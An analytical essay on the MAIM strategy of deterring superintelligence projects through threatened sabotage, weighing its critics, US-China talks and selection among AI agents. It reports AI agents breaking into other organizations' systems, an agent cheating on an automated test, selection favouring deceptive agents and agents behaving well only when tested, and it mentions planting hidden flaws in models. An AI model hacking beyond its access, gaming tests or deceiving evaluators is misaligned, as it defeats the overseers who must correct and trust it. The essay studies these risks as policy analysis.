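MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other country's cities and society | The other country's AI project |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
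| Whether it needs a second strike | Yes, its weapons must survive the first attack | No, but it must be able to reach the project in time |
| What counts as a violation | A nuclear attack, which is hard to miss | A dangerous AI project, which a rival must detect and interpret |
| Whether it must know who attacked | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| What success would mean | No nuclear war | A delay of some years until states can verify a more stable arrangement |

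The most important difference is timing. A state that never attacks should never suffer retaliation under MAD, but under MAIM it could lose a data center because a rival wrongly believed that the state was close to superintelligence. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the strategy to the public, blurs this difference by calling the American response to a rival's project "retaliation".

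Hendrycks has played down the comparison. He told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and he and Khoja later described the parallel as a teaching aid. They say that MAIM rests on features particular to AI, so critics should not expect it to meet every condition for nuclear deterrence. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the long absence of nuclear war is little evidence that MAIM would work. Hendrycks and Khoja find a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That example shows that states do attack projects they fear, but it gives less reason to expect stability, since the threat of attack alone did not stop the program.

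### A prediction and a policy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. They also recommend that states prepare for sabotage, announce when they would use it and agree on limits.

The article in Time says both that MAIM will probably "become the default regime" and that the United States "must make clear" that it will respond to a rival's destabilizing project. Hendrycks and Khoja connect these claims by explaining that, without a policy, they expect states to attack unpredictably and perhaps too early. Clear warnings and inspections are supposed to turn this into a more stable form of deterrence.

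The prediction and the policy need separate evidence. The prediction depends on what governments believe and are willing to do. In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought this way. The policy could be useful only if its safeguards reduced the danger more than new preparations for sabotage increased it. Someone could accept that states will be tempted to attack each other's data centers without wanting them to become more capable of doing so.

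A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that its authors present what they want as inevitable in the hope of making it happen. The paper's wording sometimes invites this criticism. If the United States adopted the policy and China copied it, the prediction would come true partly because the paper had recommended the policy.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is unlikely to work on terrorists, who may have no data centers to lose and may not care about their own survival, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous AI out of their hands. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, with ownership records, inspections, cameras in data centers and chips that can report their location. Developers would protect their models from theft and block requests for help with weapons. Hendrycks thinks great powers could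 cooperate on this, because neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group can make a biological weapon. He treats this as separate from denying chips to a rival great power, which the paper considers but does not focus on.

Competitiveness is supposed to keep a country strong while the standoff lasts. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends adopting AI in the armed forces, including careful use in command and control, which would require safeguards against the kind of flash war Hendrycks warned about in 2023. It also calls for more chip factories outside Taiwan. Hendrycks told Frazier that many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20 percent or more, and that losing Taiwan's factories would end the American advantage in computing power. At home, the paper favors laws that hold AI agents to basic standards and measures to keep automation from destabilizing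 politics. Hendrycks wants countries to compete on robots, chips and drones instead of superintelligence. It may be hard to keep the two separate, because better chips and more capable agents also make recursion easier.

### The restatement of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* to answer the paper's critics, and Khoja thinks it may make the case for deterrence better than the original. They argue that much of the criticism applies to the race to superintelligence itself. Poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough could provoke a premature attack with or without MAIM, so they think MAIM should be compared with an unregulated race rather than with peace. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive. They consider seeking total dominance aggressive, and argue that disrupting it can be self-defense.

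Hendrycks and Khoja then lower the standard that MAIM has to meet. The original paper said that a state could expect to lose any project its rivals found unacceptable. They say that MAIM could be useful even if a determined state raced anyway. Its rivals could respond in stages, starting with mild interference and threatening worse if it attempted recursion. The state might choose a safer method, or spend money on protection instead of research. If it fortified its data centers and refused all inspections, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but a slower race could still end in superintelligence, and rivals who had learned a state's intentions might decide to go to war.

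Hendrycks and Khoja name recursion as a clear case for sabotage and argue that states do not need an exact red line for everything else. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a term like "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line.

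They also present deterrence as a route to cooperation. A government is unlikely to accept a halt to AI development if it can't detect cheating or stop it. Espionage and the ability to sabotage would let it do both, and states might later replace them with inspections and joint enforcement.

### How Hendrycks explains the new emphasis

In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks gave two reasons for publishing the strategy when he did. New reasoning models were improving quickly, and he wanted a plan ready when governments began to take AI more seriously. The gap between the United States and China had also narrowed, which made it unsafe to assume that America could race far ahead and then dictate terms.

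He also said he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily. He sees their behavior as "largely preset" by competition and thinks public pressure might get them to spend at most 1 percent more of their budgets on safety. He expects risk to fall mostly through how the United States, China and Russia deal with one another, and he would rather see activists pressure governments. The pauses of 2026 suggest that companies have somewhat more freedom than he allowed.

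This is largely the same diagnosis as in 2023, but his preferred remedy has changed. The 2023 overview recommended a "CERN for AI". *Superintelligence Strategy* lists that idea as a less popular variant of the monopoly strategy, which it rejects.

Hendrycks has also become less pessimistic. He told Frazier that he now put the chance of a catastrophe or an extremely bad outcome at about 50 percent, down from about 80 percent some years earlier, and said there was "more of a strategy now". He did not say how much of the change was due to MAIM. He still thinks states might allow someone to build superintelligence, but only much later, perhaps through a multilateral project that clearly shared the benefits.

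## Whether the threat of sabotage would hold

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for superintelligence only if rivals would detect the project in time, judge that it had crossed a line, be willing to attack it, and stop it for long enough. Critics of MAIM doubt all four conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja have answered many of these doubts, partly by arguing that sabotage can deter without being certain to succeed. How likely success has to be depends on what a government expects to gain by racing and to lose by failing.

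### How likely sabotage must be

Suppose a government spends 20 on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds, and loses only the 20 if rivals disable it. If the probability of sabotage is *q*, the government can expect to gain 100(1 − *q*) − 20 from racing and 0 from holding back. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is below 80 percent.

That figure is hard to reach, because rivals have to detect the project, assess it, attack it and stop it. If each step had an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, rivals would disable the project only about 41 percent of the time. Each step would need about a 95 percent chance for the overall chance to exceed 80 percent.

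Deterrence is easier if the government suffers a further loss, *P*, when rivals disable its project, such as from an attack on its power grid. Fear of a rival's success makes deterrence harder, because the government then expects a loss, *F*, if it holds back. *F* is the chance that a rival succeeds multiplied by the harm that would do. Assuming that winning would remove this danger, and that a government whose project fails is as exposed as one that never raced, sabotage deters only if *q* exceeds (80 + *F*) / (100 + *F* + *P*).

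| Penalty for failure | No fear of a rival | Fear of 100 | Fear of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 300 | 20% | 36% | 60% |

MAIM is meant to be mutual, which should reduce the fear. Suppose a rival's success would be a loss of 800 to the government and has a 50 percent chance of happening, so *F* is 400. If sabotage by other states cut that chance to 12.5 percent, *F* would fall to 100. With a penalty of 100, the threshold would then drop from 80 to 60 percent.

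In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a one-third chance of sabotage was enough because mutual restraint was already worth 3 out of a possible 4, whereas holding back earns nothing here. If a government with no fear of a rival expected AI benefits worth 50 without racing, a 30 percent chance of sabotage would deter it even without a penalty. Promises to share the benefits of AI could therefore partly replace threats.

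The prize might also be far larger than 100. If success were worth 10,000 and the project still cost 20, sabotage would have to be 99.8 percent certain to deter the project. But superintelligence also brings a risk of losing control. If the prize is 100, losing control would be nine times as bad as success is good, and a government puts the risk at 5 percent, a completed project is worth 95 − 45 = 50 on average. The threshold then falls from 80 to 60 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the project is not worth starting even if nobody threatens it. Convincing governments that superintelligence is hard to control may therefore deter them more than better cyberweapons would.

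### Seeing the project in time

A satellite can find a large data center but cannot show what its computers are doing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that future projects might use hidden sites or spread their work over many places. They argue that even if a project is in the open, a rival may not be able to tell how threatening its AI is.

Even developers have trouble predicting what their own models will be able to do. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting work on superintelligence, points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. He adds that they can greatly extend a model's abilities after its main training. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025),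 a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

Events in 2026 support these critics. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company had sped up. Anthropic took about three months to notice that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than either.

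False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 projects are dangerous, and a spy agency flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag four or five dangerous projects and nine or ten harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. These rates are invented, but a government that attacked after every alarm could easily destroy more harmless projects than dangerous ones.

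Hendrycks and Khoja regard poor visibility as a problem with any race to superintelligence, but they think states can see quite a lot of what their rivals are doing. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. A state that wanted a clearer view could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

Abecassis calls this last idea circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to make the threat. Espionage could partly solve this by giving a state enough grounds to ask for inspections. A state could also demand inspections of every very large data center, whatever was inside, but it would then be threatening projects that might be harmless. Abecassis compares this to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

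### Deciding what crosses the line

The clearest line Hendrycks and Khoja draw is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that waiting for one would leave almost no margin for error. He and other critics also expect "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

For example, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" grew to 26 percent within six months. China could hardly have justified an attack at that point, but it isn't obvious that 50 or 90 percent would be a clearer justification. A rival would also have to trust Anthropic's figures or make its own estimate.

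A line around dangerous abilities might cover most work on advanced AI, because a model that is better at programming is usually more useful for AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can be vague and still deter. Laws often use words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. Delaney gives a military example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the arguments on both sides. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen. States could also start with mild sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

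These examples make a vague line more believable, but courts can settle what is reasonable, and radar can show where a jet was. Two governments might disagree about both what an AI project was doing and whether it was acceptable. Mild sabotage also works as a warning only if the victim notices it and can guess who did it and why. The general fear of sabotage may not depend on knowing who attacked, but a victim can't learn where the line is from an attack that looks like bad luck.

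Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Inspectors could count these more easily, but the restrictions would delay many benefits of AI. They would also conflict with the rest of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends that the United States build more chip factories.

### Stopping the project for long enough

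Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project rather than end it. Developers monitor training closely, so they could respond to interference by going back to the last good copy of the model. Hardware is harder to replace, but even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips belong to many organizations and differ in design, and an operator who spotted an attack could cut the power before it spread. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

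Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, doubts that physical attacks would do better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats an argument he made earlier with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is more fragile than this. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to hide or bury, and on a chip supply chain that they say powerful states could block for months or years. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which might leave an army unable to trust its own AI. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows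 the gap between the two countries. Theft would reduce the danger of domination but increase the danger of losing control, since another government would have the same AI.

Repeated sabotage could cause a long delay even if no attack stopped the project. If an attack every six months cost the developers three months of work, a two-year project would take four years. This could give safety researchers more time and let a rival keep up. The threat of such a delay is less likely to deter a government that would still want superintelligence two years late.

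Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes such a government's project likely to fail (raising *q* in the calculation), from deterrence by punishment, which threatens a loss beyond the project (raising *P*). He thinks sabotage is too unreliable for denial to work, so MAIM would come to depend on punishment and carry a much higher risk of escalation. The calculation supports his concern. If a government has a fear of 100 and expects sabotage to work 60 percent of the time, only a penalty of more than 100, the value of the prize, will deter it.

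### Risking retaliation

The threat of retaliation may deter a country from sabotaging its rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of threat as a red line that works despite being vague, but China would face the same threat if it attacked American data centers.

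Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Wildeford and Delaney, as well as a working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. However, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again if its rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

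Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change in this direction. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also expect countries to differ. Russia has a weak AI industry and little hope of catching up, so it might even prefer preventive war to waiting.

Choosing when to attack would be hard, because an early attack would rest on weak evidence and a late one might come after the rival had the means to block it. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the change took months or years. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry about the meantime, when they expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

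Delaney puts numbers on the argument, with the United States ahead and China deciding whether to attack:

- He is 70 percent confident that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, he is 60 percent confident that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If both are true, he is 60 percent confident that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

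Together, Delaney's estimates give about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to his guesses, since 80 percent at each step would give 51 percent, and 50 percent at each step would give 12.5 percent. It is the chance that sabotage would slow AI and make the United States back down, and doesn't cover whether the standoff would then last. Delaney thinks that would depend crucially on verification, because a state that suspected its rival of cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

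Some of the critics at RAND want to make AI projects harder to sabotage, the opposite of what MAIM requires. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses, hides and protects its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

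Their choice makes most sense if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one country can dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep a decisive lead. If AI instead improved very suddenly, a well-protected data center could be a serious problem, because other countries could not stop an AI that its owners had lost control of.

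### Deterrence and accidents

The 2023 overview quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents." A threat can change what a government decides to do, but losing control of an AI would be an accident. This is a serious difficulty for MAIM because a runaway AI is one of the two dangers it is supposed to prevent.

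MAIM can still prevent some accidents indirectly. A government has to choose to start an intelligence recursion, so a threat that deters recursion also prevents the accidents recursion might cause. MAIM does much less to prevent accidents in ordinary work. A threat that applied only to recursion would not have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The threat of sabotage could cause accidents. Developers who expected an attack might hurry to finish before it came, or move to a secret site where fewer people could check their work. Sabotage might also disable the software that monitors an AI while leaving the AI running. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that states can direct their threats at the riskiest methods, which gives developers a reason to choose safer ones. That could work if rivals can tell which methods a developer is using, which again depends on how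 much of each other's work they can see.

Governments could also mistake an accident for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing might reasonably suspect Washington. A training run that failed by itself could look like sabotage. The flash war story involves the same kind of error, but in these cases officials might have time to ask the other side what had happened, if they had someone to call.

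### What states have done since 2025

The United States and China agreed to create such a line in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments would also hold talks, with a meeting by November. Both governments' statements, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

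The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the White House shares CAIS's concerns about superintelligence. In its statement, China calls the talks an AI dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

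Much of the practical work remained. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought an agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely example. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

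By November 11, the United States and China had a dialogue but were still setting up the channel, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command.

An incident channel would help with accidents, which deterrence handles badly. It would also suit both sides of the debate over MAIM, since Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to talk to clarify their red lines, and Mazarr wants them to talk to reassure each other. But the more stable form of MAIM would also need inspections and some way to enforce limits, which are much harder to agree on than an incident channel.

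Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, thought neither country was yet reasoning as MAIM's proponents had predicted in Time. In his account, American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. He accepted that this could change if one side suddenly faced the prospect of defeat.

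In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. A lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence for or against MAIM, because it has several possible explanations:

- No project has come close enough to the line to provoke an attack.
- Governments are holding back because they fear sabotage, as MAIM predicts.
- Governments don't take superintelligence seriously, or fear retaliation too much to attack.
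- Sabotage has happened, and the victims mistook it for bad luck or kept quiet.

Companies' behavior provides a little more evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Sam Altman on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. If fear of Chinese sabotage were already restraining the United States, one might expect its government to discourage such plans. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, neither of his two reasons was a threat from a foreign government. This suggests deterrence was not the main reason for restraint at Anthropic, though governments may have worries they don't share with companies.

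If a government canceled or changed a project because it expected an attack, that would be better evidence that MAIM works. It would be strong evidence against MAIM if a country ran a fully autonomous recursion and capable rivals knew but did nothing.

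## Whether deterrence between states can restrain selection among AI agents

MAIM relies on threatening a government deciding whether to build superintelligence. Selection among AI agents involves no such decision. Customers, companies and armies each choose the agents that suit them, and agents with weak constraints may become more common over many choices. A rival state would have no single project to watch or attack, and no obvious point at which someone had gone too far.

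Sabotage would also be badly suited to the problem. Suppose 10 percent of the agents working in a country are weakly constrained, and a cyberattack destroys half of all agents at random. About 10 percent of the remaining agents would still be weakly constrained, and companies could replace the lost agents with copies.

MAIM is relevant to selection inside an intelligence recursion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a recursion as a population of AIs that designs its own successors, and they compare controlling it to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. Selection could be faster there than anywhere else because there would be no wait for customers to respond. If MAIM deterred states from starting a recursion, it would prevent this selection but not the slower selection in the wider economy.

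### Gradual loss of control in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that MAIM would prevent a slow loss of control. They retell much of the 2023 story about an autonomous economy and compare AI to a power grid, which a society cannot switch off without enormous harm. In a table that matches threats with responses, they assign MAIM to superweapons and to loss of control over a recursion. For the gradual "erosion of control", they recommend forecasts and fiduciary duties, which they count as part of competitiveness.

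A fiduciary duty is the kind a lawyer owes a client. An AI agent would have to be loyal to its principal (the person or company it works for) and tell the principal enough for them to give informed consent. Forecasting AIs would help people see where a series of small decisions was leading. The authors also want AIs to stay under direct human control, though they accept that automation naturally reduces people's control over particular decisions.

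These remedies would help a manager who does not understand what the company's agents are doing, but the manager would still have a reason to automate. Even if a reliable forecast showed that the industry would be unable to function without AI in ten years, a company that held back might still lose its customers next year. The forecast would be more useful to a legislature, which can bind every company at once.

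Making AI agents loyal to their owners leaves a different problem unsolved. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people lose influence even though every AI does what its owner wants. An agent that is perfectly loyal to a company may help that company replace its staff.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes another proposal that addresses this better, although it presents the proposal as a response to automation and inequality. Each citizen would hold a key to a portion of computing power that only they could activate or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold labor. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would last longer than cash payments, which a later government could stop. Such a government might also find a way to cancel the keys, but it would at least have to take away something people were using.

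### Four ways to change the outcome

In the earlier population example, 10 percent of agents are weakly constrained and spread 1.2 times as fast as the others. Suppose a generation lasts one month.

| Change to the example | When weakly constrained agents become a majority |
|---|---|
| None | Month 13 |
| Each generation lasts two months | Month 26 |
| They start at 1 percent of agents | Month 26 |
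| Their advantage is 1.1 instead of 1.2 | Month 24 |
| They have no advantage | Never: their share stays at 10 percent |
| Developers correct 10 percent of them per generation | Never: their share settles at 40 percent |
| Their advantage is 1.1 and developers correct 10 percent | Never: their share falls toward zero |

Longer generations and a smaller starting share only delay the point at which weakly constrained agents become the majority. Removing their advantage stops the spread, and correcting enough of them reverses it. A smaller advantage also reduces the amount of correction needed. With an advantage of 1.1, developers could eliminate weakly constrained agents by correcting about 9 percent of them per generation, instead of about 17 percent.

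If people correct agents at a fixed rate per month, slowing the generations can reduce the share of weakly constrained agents in the long run, as well as delay their spread. Suppose inspectors correct 10 percent of weakly constrained agents each month. With one-month generations, the share of these agents settles at 40 percent. With two-month generations, inspectors correct 19 percent per generation, and the weakly constrained agents die out. This example assumes that their advantage per generation stays the same, but it shows why a delay could matter if people used it for inspection.

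The table below gives a rough judgment of what each policy could do.

| Policy | Advantage of weak constraints | Variation among agents | Speed of generations | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Could prevent the fastest generations, in a recursion | Only indirect, by buying time |
| Export controls | Almost no effect | Limits who can build new models | Slows new models, but not new instructions | Little effect |
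| Liability | Reduces it if victims can identify who is responsible | Discourages risky types | May lengthen testing | Gives owners a reason to correct agents |
| Licensing | Shuts unlicensed agents out of legal markets | Keeps out types that fail a test | Adds a wait before release | A regulator can withdraw a license |
| Monitoring | Makes penalties more likely | Reveals new types | No effect by itself | Shows which agents need correcting |

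### Prices, tests and the advantage of weak constraints

A recent experiment shows how strongly a payment rule can influence selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

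Each agent earned 100 units per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money on average. Accuracy there rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other market, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote cost one unit, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, so they could not have adopted a strategy to exploit the rule.

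In a third group, the researchers removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. This change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording the prompts may explain part of the rise in the first market. Accuracy in the first market still ended significantly higher than in the random group.

The fine for wrong answers resembles liability, and it favored the agents people would want. But the researchers caught every mistake. If they had caught one in ten, an agent that was always wrong would still have earned 50 units per round on average. Nobody wanted wrong answers in the token market either, but agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Lawmakers who penalize one harmful trait could similarly make another more common if the two are linked.

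*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers what happens when AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get. If an AI can gain computing power by deceiving its human evaluators as well as by being capable, selection increases both deception and capability. Harris suggests allocating computing power based on performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment. This would help against flattery, though an AI may cheat on an automated test, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

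Harris also shows that an AI that spreads quickly but designs poor successors can lose in the long run to a slower one that designs good successors. The population example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that agents pass on their constraints unless developers correct them. Harris's model leaves out AIs that communicate or that change their designs in response to what people do.

Export controls affect how much computing power a country has, but Harris's model concerns which AIs receive it. If controls halved a country's supply of chips, companies there might still give the remaining chips to their most profitable agents, and scarcity could make them select more strictly for profit.

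### Variation and speed without new models

Some of the nonproliferation proposals would reduce variation. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights (the numerical parameters) of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Their aim is to stop terrorists, but the ban would also prevent strangers from modifying those models and removing their safeguards. It would do little about the many agents that companies can build on less dangerous models.

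Variation among agents is also useful, so a government would not want to remove all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues would let customers choose faster, funnier or more formal agents within basic legal limits. Licensing could exclude agents that fail a test of those limits, but not agents that behave well only when tested.

Controls on chips can slow the training of new models. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests chips that need permission to switch between training a model and running one. But Pilgrim and colleagues produced 1,751 different agents without training anything, by rewording the instructions of one existing model. Companies can do the same with a model they rent. A freeze on training would therefore leave much selection in place, although it would limit what the agents could do.

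### The countermeasures of 2023

In the natural selection paper, Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and admits that each has weaknesses. He hopes that if one misses a problem, the others will catch it.

Hendrycks starts with the objectives that developers use in training. A badly chosen objective can reward the wrong behavior. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle through three targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. A single moral theory could also be a dangerous objective, so Hendrycks suggests a simulated "moral parliament". If people thought utilitarianism 40 percent likely to be right, it would get 40 percent of the delegates, who would bargain with delegates for other theories. This might prevent an AI from taking one theory to an extreme, but it would not stop an AI from behaving well in tests and acting differently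 afterward.

Because of that problem, Hendrycks proposes safeguards inside the AI. An "artificial conscience" would be a separate module that reviews the actions an agent is considering and blocks immoral ones. Developers could also examine a model's inner workings, perhaps with the help of other AIs, to see whether it is honest. He warns that selection could favor self-deception, because an agent that sincerely believes a harmful plan is safe would pass an honesty test. *Evolving Deception* provides some evidence for this concern, since its agents increasingly justified or played down their deception as they adapted to competition. However, this change in what the agents wrote does not establish what the models believed.

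Making each AI safe would still not be enough, because agents can frustrate one another's goals. Hendrycks calls this goal subordination. In 2010, for example, one part of the US government encouraged Americans to eat more cheese while another told them to eat less saturated fat. Similarly, if an AI divides a task among other AIs, they could work against each other or protect themselves at the expense of the task.

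His most ambitious answer is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that, with human help, would stop any AI from dominating the rest. He takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together against would-be tyrants. The Leviathan works only if no agent is stronger than all the others combined. If one AI had 40 percent of the power and nine equal AIs shared the rest, seven of the nine would have to join forces to outweigh it. With 51 percent, it would be stronger than all nine together.

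The AIs in the alliance might also turn on people. Hendrycks therefore wants them to depend on humans in some way, as the algae in a coral reef depend on the coral. He concedes that people would have little to offer advanced AIs, and that selection might eventually favor AIs that escape any dependence people imposed.

MAIM is similar to a Leviathan but applies to states rather than AIs. Both are better at stopping a single bid for power than at stopping a trait from spreading through a whole population. If most of the AIs in a Leviathan became weakly constrained, they would have little reason to punish others for having weak constraints.

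The last safeguard is regulation. In 2023 Hendrycks cited aviation as a model, because the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft before they enter service and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95 percent in 20 years. Two years later, he and his colleagues instead preferred mandatory testing and liability to licensing, arguing that good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Liability can adapt more quickly than licensing, but it usually applies after someone has been hurt.

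### Finding out which agent did it

Hendrycks and colleagues propose holding developers partly responsible when someone uses their AI maliciously to cause serious harm. That would not cover an agent that misleads customers on behalf of an ordinary company. For such cases, they propose that the agents themselves have legal duties to take reasonable care not to harm the public, not to lie, and to be loyal to their principals. The authors think the rule against lying can be stricter than the law for people, which permits most lies, because AIs have less claim to free speech and are easier to test.

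A court can enforce any of this only if someone can trace the agent. Hendrycks and colleagues would give each agent an identifier linked to a person or company, and have agents refuse to deal with any that lacked one. If weakly constrained agents lost a sixth of their business to such refusals, and agents spread in proportion to their business, a 1.2-fold advantage would disappear.

An identifier shows who is behind an agent, but not how the agent behaves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes "identity binding", which links an agent to a legal identity, from certification, which gives assurance about its behavior. A weakly constrained agent with a registered owner would still have identity binding. It would lose its advantage only if the owner faced a real risk of being held liable for the harm it did.

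Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that holding owners liable will not be enough, because agents will do things that no person reviews. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and defend itself in court, so a court could fine it. Only an AI with the A-corp's digital certificate could act in its name, which would tie each action to the A-corp and its owners.

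Arbel and colleagues use selection in their argument. An AI in charge of an A-corp needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it has reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to have coherent goals and to obey the law when breaking it would do them more harm than good.

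This would make liability work better, but only where enforcement made breaking the law unprofitable. The proposal is also in tension with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against giving AIs property rights because they could multiply far faster than people. Human ownership of A-corps reduces the conflict, though an owner who understood little of what an A-corp did would have mostly nominal control over it.

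*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organizations admit only registered agents to activities with legal consequences. It opposes letting the companies that build agents own the registration system, because of the conflict of interest. It also finds that the law has not settled who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. Until courts or legislatures settle this, a company may reasonably expect to avoid paying for some of the harm its agents cause.

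### Buying time while rivals adopt faster

The best argument for MAIM here is that it could give people time to build these institutions. If states held back from a recursion, agents would probably improve more slowly, giving courts and regulators longer to learn how to deal with them. The standoff might also lead to the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. They also think growing wealth from AI could improve relations between states.

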